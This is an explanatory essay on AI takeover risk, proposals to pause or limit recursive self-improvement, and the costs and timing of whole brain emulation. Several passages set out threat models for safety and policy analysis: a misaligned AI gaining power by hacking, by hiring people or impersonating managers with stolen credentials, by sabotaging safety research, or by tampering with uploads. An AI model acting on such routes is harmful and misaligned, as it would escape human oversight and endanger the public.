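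Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there is no particular reason to expect that evolution made humans as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends mainly on knowledge and tools, not biology. AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people more capable. They think the relevant contest is between people using AI and AI acting alone, and that people can win it.

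But even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting and persuasion, an AI might gain power in other ways. Hacking seems closer to chess, where they agree that fast computation gives machines a decisive advantage. A person using AI would also have to keep up with it. Checking every step can make them much slower than an AI acting alone, but if they check very little, they may no longer be in control.

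Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this would not take a scientific breakthrough. Part of their case is that organisations have good reasons to keep people involved. Narayanan's team found that AI agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Narayanan thinks that, for now, an agent can be at most two of three things: general-purpose, fully automated, and used where mistakes have serious consequences.

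Some researchers worry about a future in which misaligned AI owns companies and hires and fires people. Narayanan thinks such a future would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government even if the AI were aligned. He thinks policy should prevent it, and criticises people who treat it as inevitable and hope alignment will make it safe.

Narayanan has recently given more weight to recursive self-improvement. Discussing Anthropic's figures on automated research in September 2026, he said he expected no sudden change even if AI did every task that people could clearly specify, because people would still do the loosely defined work between tasks. He considers this bottleneck desirable because it gives people points at which to oversee the process. But he added that fully autonomous self-improvement could disrupt this arrangement, and called it a more important and practical target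 for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. In *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October episode of The Ezra Klein Show, he argued that past technological revolutions still provide a road map for AI.

### Whether AI needs permission to act

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against the idea that a cleverer AI would immediately transform the economy. It is less convincing about harm, because software connected to a network can act without anyone having adopted it. For example, Hugging Face had not deployed the agents that broke into its systems.

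In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this point. They agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and say that the danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI with internet access, so slow adoption would not protect people from it either.

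Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, making society better able to withstand attacks from any source. Governments could help schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their computer systems, and could screen orders for materials used in biological weapons. They point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years. Although these tools were freely available, they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

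But defenders had years to learn to use those tools. Even so, teenagers could for a time take major websites offline, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition to AI may not be smooth either. They also think the US government is bad at the coordinated, routine policymaking that resilience requires. If hacking ability advanced several years in a few months, many organisations would have little time to prepare. The speed of AI progress therefore matters for this kind of risk, even if AI's economic effects take decades.

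An AI would need more than hacking to take control of a society, but it might be able to direct people and factories without a body, since many workers already receive their instructions and pay electronically. With money or stolen passwords, it could hire people, place orders or impersonate a manager. It could then use existing factories instead of waiting years to build its own.

Large projects would still take time and attract attention. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulation could slow even a generally superhuman AI. Anthropic notes that greater intelligence cannot reveal a drug's effects over decades of use, or bring elections forward. Workers could refuse suspicious orders, and banks could freeze accounts. These safeguards would work best if people had reason to question the AI's instructions. They would protect less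 well if companies had already put AI in charge of purchasing, hiring and production.

Narayanan is right that people would choose whether to give AI such authority. But a company that lets AI decide quickly could gain an advantage over one that waits for human approval, and each company might hand over a little more authority in response to its competitors. His position therefore requires governments to prevent choices that individual companies have good commercial reasons to make.

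Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, broadly sympathises with the sceptics. He thinks their best arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction, and finds none of them decisive. He notes that sceptics have often underestimated AI's capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025.

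Forecasts of AI's effects on society have a weaker record than forecasts of its capabilities. Williams says that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, covering the years to 2026, has held up surprisingly well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the scenario's technical predictions, but say that its predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. So success in predicting what AI can do is limited evidence that someone can predict how much power it will have.

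### Proposals to slow the rise

Ord suggests restricting recursive self-improvement through legislation, industry standards or company policy. These rules could, for example, limit how much capability may rise each month, require pauses when AI reaches certain levels, preserve meaningful human control, or ban some approaches.

A monthly limit on capability gains would directly address the danger of large jumps between models. To enforce it, regulators would have to test the models that companies use internally as well as those they release. They would also need an agreed measure of capability, which does not exist. If the limit applied to an average score on many benchmarks, a dangerous ability such as hacking could rise sharply while the average rose slowly. Separate limits for the most dangerous abilities would reduce this problem, but only for abilities that someone had thought to measure.

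Chan and colleagues propose similar limits and ways to pause automated research at particular data centres. They also want companies to run some tests on computers with no outside connection. But first, they want governments to find out what is happening inside AI companies. They argue that existing reporting rules, including laws in California and New York, either do not adequately cover AI's use in internal research or do not specify what companies must report. Outside auditors could work within the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants.

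Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. It expects that it would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company would achieve little, because another would take the lead. An effective agreement would have to include several companies in more than one country, and specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

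Verification is the main technical obstacle. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and it uses chips that also have many ordinary purposes. A company that secretly continued while others paused could gain a large lead. Anthropic points out that countries have verified difficult agreements before, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but that building the necessary systems and trust took decades.

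Competition makes agreement harder still. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, considers a joint pause unlikely while leading AI companies are racing to build more powerful models and preparing to sell shares to the public. She also reports that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a promise to train a system only if it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". His reasoning is consistent with Anthropic's support for a joint pause, but the abandoned promise shows that a voluntary commitment may not survive competition.

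Governments face similar pressure. President Trump told other leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). Narayanan disputes the premise because he thinks no single capability would unlock AI's economic benefits, which depend on decades of work to put AI to use. If he is right, a country that paused would lose less than its leaders fear. But a temporary lead in cyberattack could be valuable even if the economic benefits came slowly, so governments would still have a military reason to race.

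Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading could lead to increasingly intrusive controls. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the basic techniques for building AI are widely known. Restrictions might delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, and governments might then require licences for AI models or limit the publication of research. Chan and colleagues add that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except one it favoured.

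These objections apply less to rules about fully automated AI research, which would affect a few companies with large data centres and leave the public free to use existing models. Such rules also have some support from people who otherwise disagree. Narayanan endorses this target for regulation, and OpenAI has written of fully autonomous self-improvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". The difficulty is deciding which research counts as fully automated, because people can remain formally in charge of a process they no longer understand. A long halt might also allow time for uploading to be developed.

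### Spending AI labour on safety

The AI that speeds up capabilities could also speed up safety research. Anthropic's agents have already outperformed two human researchers on one safety problem, using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage more of this work with tax incentives, prizes and access to computing power.

Suppose AI makes capability research ten times faster but safety research only five times faster. After a year, capabilities will have advanced by ten years of progress at today's rate, and safety by five. If a company paused capability research for six months but continued safety research at the faster rate, it would gain two and a half years of safety progress. The same pause before AI could speed up research would gain only six months.

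This is a reason to save a pause for when AI can do useful safety research. But by then the systems would be more dangerous, and a company that broke the agreement would gain more from each month of secret work.

The calculation also assumes that people can trust the research. A misaligned AI might produce safety methods that look sound but have hidden weaknesses, and Chan and colleagues describe using AI to oversee AI reliably as an unsolved problem. Tasks with a clear score avoid some of this difficulty, but people still have to choose the problem and how to score it, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. Narayanan expects evaluating AI systems to be hard to automate because it depends so much on judgement. If he is right, safety research may speed up much less than capability research.

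Anthropic leaves open the more hopeful possibility that well-aligned models could find solutions that people have not, or be wise enough to stop development if they find none. The models would have to be trustworthy before they began this work. Developers would therefore need good evidence of whether the first fully automated researchers could be trusted, while they could still compare the AI's work with that of human experts.

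Even a trustworthy superintelligence might arrive too late to help with some problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that new weapons could be developed before it arrives, and that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins. A company or country with a decisive lead would have little reason to give it up. Forethought therefore recommends starting some work now, such as spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and building AI tools that help people negotiate and make decisions.

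## When a human brain could be emulated

To emulate a particular person's brain, researchers would have to scan it to find out which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. They would also have to learn the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience. The scan would correspond to the weights of an artificial neural network, and the rules to the program that runs and trains the network.

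*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at a chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same behaviour. A language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. It may copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or fail to find it. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data. That model would be a simulation, however well it predicted brain activity, unless it also reproduced the causes of that activity.

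### Scanning one brain

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, joined by roughly 170 trillion connections called synapses. Telling synapses apart requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres, roughly a five-thousandth of the width of a human hair. No method comes close to this in a living brain. Magnetic resonance imaging resolves details of about 100,000 nanometres, and microscopes that can see single cells in living tissue reach only about a millimetre deep. Researchers therefore have to work on a dead brain, and the process destroys it:

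1. They fix the brain with chemicals, which preserve its structure.
2. They slice it into sections about 30 nanometres thick for an electron microscope, or soak small blocks of it in a gel that swells and enlarges the tissue about 20 times. An ordinary light microscope can distinguish details down to about 200 nanometres, so in the enlarged tissue it can distinguish details that were originally 10 nanometres across.
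3. They stain the tissue. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. In expanded tissue, fluorescent antibodies can mark particular proteins, such as the receptors that affect how a synapse responds. Current methods mark four to six proteins at a time, and up to 20 over several rounds.
4. They image every part of the tissue. A fruit fly's brain took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).
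5. They reconstruct the wiring. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron, and people correct its mistakes, such as splitting one neuron in two or merging two into one.

A single electron microscope would need about 190,000 years to image a human brain, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong. The memo multiplies 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain by 2,400, the ratio of the two brains' volumes. It treats the mouse scan as already done, but nobody has yet imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution. The 80 microscope-years is still a reasonable figure, because *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) cites a Wellcome Trust projection of 20 microscopes running for about five years, or about 100 microscope-years.

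Expansion microscopy could be much faster. The most advanced version images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Other microscopes collect images 56 times as fast, but not yet in enough detail. If engineers could combine that speed with the necessary detail, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years, which the memo estimates would cost around $4 billion. The scan would then take a year with 16,000 microscopes, or three months with 64,000.

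The images would take up one to three zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). The wiring diagram would take up less than a hundred-thousandth as much. If each synapse takes about 100 bits to describe, 170 trillion synapses would take about two petabytes.

Reconstruction has been the most labour-intensive step. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over three and a half hours correcting the reconstruction of each neuron, and at that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, reduces this work about 80-fold. A whole brain would still take nearly four billion hours, or a year's work for almost two million people. The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, so that neighbouring cells show up in different colours.

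The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. For the total to fall to about a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent, even though human neurons are larger and more complicated than a fly's.

### Learning how neurons compute and change

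Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron behaves over milliseconds. It combines the signals it receives and either fires or doesn't, and researchers have tested the equations for this over decades. They still disagree about how much detail a model needs. Some models treat a neuron as a single point, while others divide it into compartments that each do part of the computation, and these need roughly 100 times as much computing power.

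Learning is harder to model. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and over days and weeks the brain grows new ones and removes others. Existing models of these changes reproduce particular laboratory experiments, but nobody knows whether they hold for brain activity in everyday life. Better data is also difficult to collect, because imaging a synapse in enough detail destroys it, so researchers can't see how the same synapse would have changed by the next day.

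Learning also depends on chemistry that most models leave out. Sedatives called benzodiazepines impair memory formation, as does lack of sleep. By contrast, people who lose a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The LessWrong memo infers that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble the original person after long-term drug use, recognisable but with a changed personality. It also warns that the errors could push the emulation into states that no living brain can enter. People with brain injuries are weak evidence about how such an emulation would behave, since their remaining tissue still follows the correct rules.

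Most existing brain models, and most estimates of what a human emulation would require, leave out long-term learning. Without it, an emulation could process what it saw and heard but couldn't form lasting memories or adapt to anything new. According to the memo, it would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. That might be long enough to test whether it recognised a face, but not for it to do a job or maintain a friendship.

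To learn the missing rules, researchers could grow neurons of a known type, stimulate them in a controlled way, and then fix and examine them. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed, because nobody has tried to work out the full rules for even one type of neuron. The human brain has between a hundred and a thousand types. Researchers might not have to repeat this expense for each upload, because people's brains probably differ mostly in their wiring.

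Researchers could also simulate the molecules inside a synapse. One such simulation took about 2,400 processor-hours to model ten seconds of activity in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse forms, and it included only one of the chemical pathways involved in learning. By the memo's estimate, each simulated measurement now costs at least a thousand times as much as a laboratory one, but simulation has more room to improve.

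Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with small animals. Researchers would record the activity of an animal's neurons, map the same animal's wiring, and learn to predict the activity from the wiring. They could then infer how neurons behave in larger brains, where recording them all is impossible. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus has recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then imaged the same fish's brain. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

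### What researchers have achieved so far

Wiring diagrams are well ahead of working models, as figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons show.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | About ten complete | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | Fewer than a million | Whole brain imaged, correction under way | Some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
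| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | Single regions, such as 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully corrected | All neurons in simplified form, with guessed wiring |

The roundworm shows that a wiring diagram alone may achieve little. Scientists published the first diagram of the worm's nervous system in 1986, yet no model reproduces the worm's full behaviour, and the most advanced cannot learn. One reason is that researchers lack data on what the neurons do. The worm bends and swings its head so quickly that they have recorded at most about half of its neurons at once, and fewer than a third when it moves freely.

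The largest complete map is now of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Google Research, *A connectomics milestone*). Reconstructing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour (MRC LMB, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*), or about half an hour per neuron.

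Another map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, published in June 2026, suggests that local circuits throughout the nervous system help to control behaviour. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes this as a challenge to the idea of central control. If the human nervous system works similarly, emulating only the brain would leave out part of what produces movement.

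In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the most convincing working model of a fly, a network of about 140,000 simplified neurons based on a real fly's wiring diagram. When they stimulated its taste neurons with simulated sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, in a pattern that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. Most of its neurons were silent during the test, and the model couldn't fly, court a mate or learn.

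In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that Eon connected the Berkeley model to a simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body's senses to the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and uses that activity to steer the body. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, works out how to move the legs. Eon's engineers chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and the visual signals had little effect on what the fly did.

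Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains that realistic walking is therefore poor evidence of an accurate brain model, because training can make up for the wrong brain. A better test would compare the fly's real wiring with a randomly connected network. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The Berkeley result is stronger evidence because the researchers compared the model's activity with that of real flies.

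The closest attempt at a human brain also came in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed. The researchers guessed the wiring from a scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The result showed that computers can run a network of this size, but not that the network behaves like any person's brain.

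### Forecasts that assume no AGI

In 2008 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, then a largely theoretical idea. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the rate at which scientists can record neural activity has since risen about 100-fold. Scientists can now record about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, up from a few thousand in 2008.

Current recordings of brain activity still fall far short of a whole human brain. Measuring each of its neurons 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements a second. The best recordings measure a million neurons about 20 times a second, which produces about 20 million measurements a second, or nearly a million times fewer. Wiring diagrams don't face this limit, because researchers can take as long as they need to image preserved tissue.

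Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects a well-tested emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. Costs could be ten times higher, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

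Schons's forecast assumes that costs keep falling. By his rough extrapolation from today's prices, the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion, more than he expects the entire emulation to cost. He also expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality. Uploading a specific person would come later.

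The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* similarly says that human emulation will happen eventually but is likely a few decades away. One of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 report, so this is not independent support. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and the LessWrong memo puts yearly spending in the low tens of millions of dollars. The memo says that funding on the scale of AI research would bring the date forward considerably, but that such funding is unlikely before AGI.

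### How much faster it could be after AGI

Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole process, because it consists of dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many involve handling tissue. The LessWrong memo estimates how long the slowest steps would take if AI removed every delay that isn't physical.

| Step | Time | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
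| Learning the rules | 3 to 12 months | Choosing experiments, simulating synapses | Growing neurons, at 1 to 3 months a batch |
| Testing on mice | 2 to 4 months | Tracing neurons, finding the causes of errors | Preparing and imaging each brain, checking behaviour |
| Scanning a person | 2 to 4 months | Tracing neurons, designing microscopes and robots | Several weeks of chemical preparation, then imaging |

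The steps mostly have to happen in order. Scientists can't test an emulated mouse before they have some of the rules, and they would want the mouse emulation to work before they destroyed a human brain to scan it. If the scan missed an important protein, they couldn't scan the same brain again.

The times in the table add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo's very optimistic total is about six months, which would require simulation to replace most experiments, every step to work the first time, and around $10 billion of equipment. More realistically, according to the memo, the process could easily take over a year. Its summary is more cautious and suggests that emulation could come several years after AGI, but probably not several months after.

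Even the shorter estimates depend on a huge expansion of manufacturing. The world makes a few hundred of the relevant research microscopes each year, so the 64,000 needed for a three-month scan would take more than a century to build at the current rate. The memo estimates that factories could build 16,000 in three months with about 2,000 workers, if suppliers could provide enough cameras, lasers and other parts. To keep to the six-month schedule, companies would have to build several times that number while other scientists were still learning the rules.

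The estimate also assumes help from superintelligent AI. An AGI that only matched skilled researchers could automate most of the tracing and run many lines of research at once, but it might take longer to find the learning rules. A project that started when AGI arrived would therefore be unlikely to finish during a one-year takeoff.

A superintelligence might find an entirely different way to scan a brain. The memo's author doubts this, because any method would have to extract petabytes of detail from tissue that blocks or scatters most signals, but didn't investigate the alternatives in depth. X-rays can already image fixed tissue at a resolution of under 40 nanometres without slicing it, but only in samples tens of micrometres across. Scanning a human brain at the speed of this X-ray imaging would take millions of years.

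### What an upload would cost to run

The memo bases its estimate on one of the 2025 report's models, which divides each neuron into five compartments. Running this model at human speed takes about 1.4 × 10^19 calculations a second, nearly all of them for synapses. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 67 trillion calculations of this kind a second, so the model would need about 209,000 of these chips.

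Much of that work is unnecessary, because the model updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, but neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so usually nothing has changed. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives would make the whole program an estimated 10 to 50 times faster. The main limit would then be memory, because the chips have to store the state of every synapse even when it is idle. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, and the memo assumes it rents for $2 an hour.

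| Treatment of weak synapses | Memory | H100-class chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 3.5 petabytes | About 40,000 | About $80,000 |
| Remove some | 2 petabytes | About 20,000 | About $40,000 |
| Remove most | 1 petabyte | About 10,000 | About $20,000 |

At $40,000 an hour, running one upload would cost about $350 million a year. Removing weak synapses would save the most money, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works without them.

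An upload could run at up to about five times human speed. Each step of the program simulates 100 microseconds of brain activity. With 20,000 chips, each chip would update about 4.3 million neurons per step, which takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, each step has to finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is less than the update alone takes. Running at five times human speed would reduce the cost to about $8,000 per hour of the upload's experience, if the chips could communicate quickly enough. Nobody has tested this at such a scale, and slow communication was the main reason the Fudan simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed.

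### Which assumptions matter most

When a human brain could be emulated depends most on how much detail the emulation needs. If one byte per synapse were enough, the wiring would fit in the memory of about 2,100 H100s, and updating the neurons would take a similar number. If an emulation had to track individual molecules, no foreseeable computer could run it. It is also unclear how much detail the scan must capture. Schons warns that researchers might discover they need to mark hundreds of proteins in each neuron. At five proteins a round, marking 200 would take 40 rounds of staining and imaging. Current methods can mark only about 20 proteins in total.

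Better chips would also reduce the number needed. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 7,000 of them could store the two petabytes in the middle row of the table. The cost would fall less than the number of chips, because newer chips cost more to rent.

The memo's figures are rough. Its author wrote it with help from Anthropic's Claude and says that the appendices, which contain most of the cost calculations, are mostly Claude's work and less polished than the rest. A reader who agreed with the memo's conclusions advised the author to explain this at the top, because people tend to dismiss AI-written posts. Readers can check most of the arithmetic, but the assumptions about biology are harder to check.

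A more fundamental objection appears in the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), where one commenter calls it "totally impractical" to emulate a brain without understanding its algorithms. The commenter compares the problem to recreating the 1972 video game Pong. Anyone who understands the game can write a version that runs on almost any computer, but a simulation of every transistor in the original hardware would be too slow to play, even on the fastest modern machine. On this view, copying a brain piece by piece would waste nearly all the computing power.

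*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes and disputes the argument that a brain could be emulated even if nobody understood the whole. According to this argument, brain cells are small and have limited complexity, so scientists should eventually be able to understand how each kind processes signals. Emulating every cell would then emulate the brain.

The Pong comparison shows that copying something at the wrong level of detail can make the copy hopelessly slow, but it doesn't show that neurons are the wrong level. If a neuron affects its neighbours according to fairly simple rules, a program can ignore the molecules inside it, just as a program for Pong can ignore the transistors. If the rules are more complicated, the memo's estimates of time and cost are far too low. Researchers could test this in a fly or a worm by adding biological details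 to a model one at a time and checking whether each one improves the model's predictions of the animal's behaviour.

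## Whether uploads arriving before superintelligence would make the outcome safer

An upload would start with the motives of a particular person, whereas an AI system starts with whatever aims its training produced, which its developers may not know. Some researchers therefore hope that uploads will exist before superintelligence, so that minds with human motives can help decide how a superintelligence behaves. Others think that research into uploading would bring dangerous AI sooner, or that uploads would come too late to matter.

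### Three orders of arrival

The order of arrival determines who does the decisive research and whose values guide it.

| Order | Who does the research that shapes superintelligence | Whose values guide it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads, then AGI, then superintelligence | Uploads and biological humans | Those of the people scanned, if the copies are accurate |
| AGI, then uploads, then superintelligence | AGI systems at first, later joined by uploads | Those that training gave the AGI, with people and later uploads as a check |
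| AGI, then superintelligence, then uploads | AGI systems, under whatever supervision people can manage | Those that training gave the AGI, with only biological humans as a check |

Even optimistic forecasts put a generic human emulation in the late 2040s, so AGI would have to be decades away for uploads to come before it.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon mentions another possibility. An AGI that people only partly control could develop uploading, and the uploads could then build more advanced AI. This fits the forecasts better, but people would have to trust the AGI's brain science. A misaligned AGI could slightly alter the learning rules or wiring to produce uploads that favoured its aims.

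If people could trust an AGI to develop uploading, they might ask it to work on alignment instead. Uploads would help only if the AGI's brain science were easier to check than its alignment research. It might be, because researchers could repeat the AGI's measurements of neurons, and friends could question the upload about shared memories. Researchers cannot run a comparable test of alignment methods on a superintelligence that does not exist yet.

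If uploads arrive last, they have no influence on the first superintelligence. Bostrom's argument about the order of technologies, in *Superintelligence* (2014), does not settle whether uploads or superintelligence should come first. He would prefer superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. A well-behaved superintelligence could make uploading safer too, but uploads might also make superintelligence safer.

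### The case for uploads first

Salamon argues that people could prepare for uploads before the technology was ready, because they know much more about human psychology than about the psychology of any future AI. They could choose carefully whom to scan, and design institutions that gave uploads good reasons to behave well.

Uploads could also give a cautious project more time to work on safety. Salamon points out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in developing the atomic bomb. If a project with a lead like that had uploads running 1,000 times faster than people, the uploads would have 4,000 years of thinking time before a rival caught up. The project would then have less reason to cut corners.

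This argument depends heavily on how fast uploads run. By the previous section's estimate, an upload could run at no more than about five times human speed, which would turn a four-year lead into 20 years of thinking and a three-month lead into 15 months. Faster thinking would not speed up physical experiments, so a one-day experiment would seem to take almost three years to an upload running 1,000 times faster than a person.

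Salamon also suggests that uploads could keep up with AI as computers improve. If computers become twice as fast, biological researchers have half as long to react to an AI program. Uploads would also think twice as fast, so the program would seem no faster to them than before. But better algorithms would speed up the AI without speeding up the uploads, and algorithms account for a large part of recent AI progress.

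In her 2011 abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon adds that many fast copies could monitor later AI systems that were less like humans. She also expects uploads to have more time to think per unit of computing power, and so to rely more on theory and less on brute force when designing AI. That would require uploads that need little computing power. If each one occupied about 20,000 advanced chips, biological researchers could do far more thinking for the same computing power.

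The writer Holden Karnofsky uses the term "digital people" for uploads and similar minds. Others have since argued that a society with digital people would be better prepared for hostile AI, because it would already have had to deal with criminals who could think quickly and copy themselves. It would also have had to protect digital people from anyone who stole a copy and ran it on a private server. It would therefore watch large computer systems more closely than people do today. It might also have less use for AI, since digital people could do some of the same work. But a larger digital workforce could speed up the whole economy, including AI research.

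Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a workshop connected with the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of participants thought uploads would allow a safer approach to AGI. Yudkowsky recalled that "literally everyone" at the workshops after the Summit wished uploads could come first. The participants shared an interest in the subject, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts in general believed. Yudkowsky also thought nobody knew how to get uploads without getting something more dangerous first.

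### Neuromorphic AI as a by-product

Yudkowsky worried about neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's working principles without copying any particular person. Such an AI might learn as well as a human but lack human emotions and a human upbringing. Byrnes expects AI developers to discover the brain's learning method whether or not anyone pursues uploading. The question is whether uploading research would help them do it.

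Bostrom thinks the outcome would probably be safer if uploads arrived before superintelligence. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), he also writes that a crude form of emulation would probably come before an accurate one and produce "a distorted human-ish mind". He expects the research to spill over into neuromorphic AI even before the crude form arrives.

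*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* extends this into an argument against the whole field. Its author thinks a complete upload would be very valuable, because it could improve itself and then help prevent a catastrophe. But researchers will master some parts years before others. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron might already help AI developers, who need a system that works, whether or not it resembles a particular person. The author concludes that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be harmful, and that a project is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

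Machine learning could make the problem worse. If researchers did not know how some part of the brain learned, they could train an artificial network to fill the gap. Training a part to work well is easier than training it to work as it does in a human. The result might behave like the original person for half a minute, then gradually diverge as its artificial parts learned differently from the ones they replaced. The researchers would also have shown AI companies how to combine pieces of a brain with ordinary machine learning.

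A project could not count on secrecy to avoid this, because according to the essay, a project that large would probably leak before it had a complete upload. Copying a brain without trying to understand it would not help much either, because anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reaches a very different estimate of the danger. Its guesses are that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, so an investment of that size would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The 3% reflects the history of the field, in which early neural networks drew a good deal on neuroscience but transformers and most other recent innovations drew nothing from it.

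The memo's estimate is for a modest addition to current research, most of which would not come close to an upload. The essay's estimate is for a project that makes serious progress, and the essay attributes the lack of past spillover to neuroscience not having advanced far enough. The historical record is therefore good evidence that a small grant would do little harm, but weak evidence about a project close to success.

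Byrnes takes a position between them. By default, he would guess that an emulation project is harmful, but he strongly supports some efforts to map the brain's wiring. He thinks a complete map would give AI developers little new information, because many papers already describe the cortex, where most learning happens. He believes human drives such as compassion depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain. Scientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate the work would take centuries. A wiring map could show them which groups to study first, and the results might help researchers give an AI better motives.

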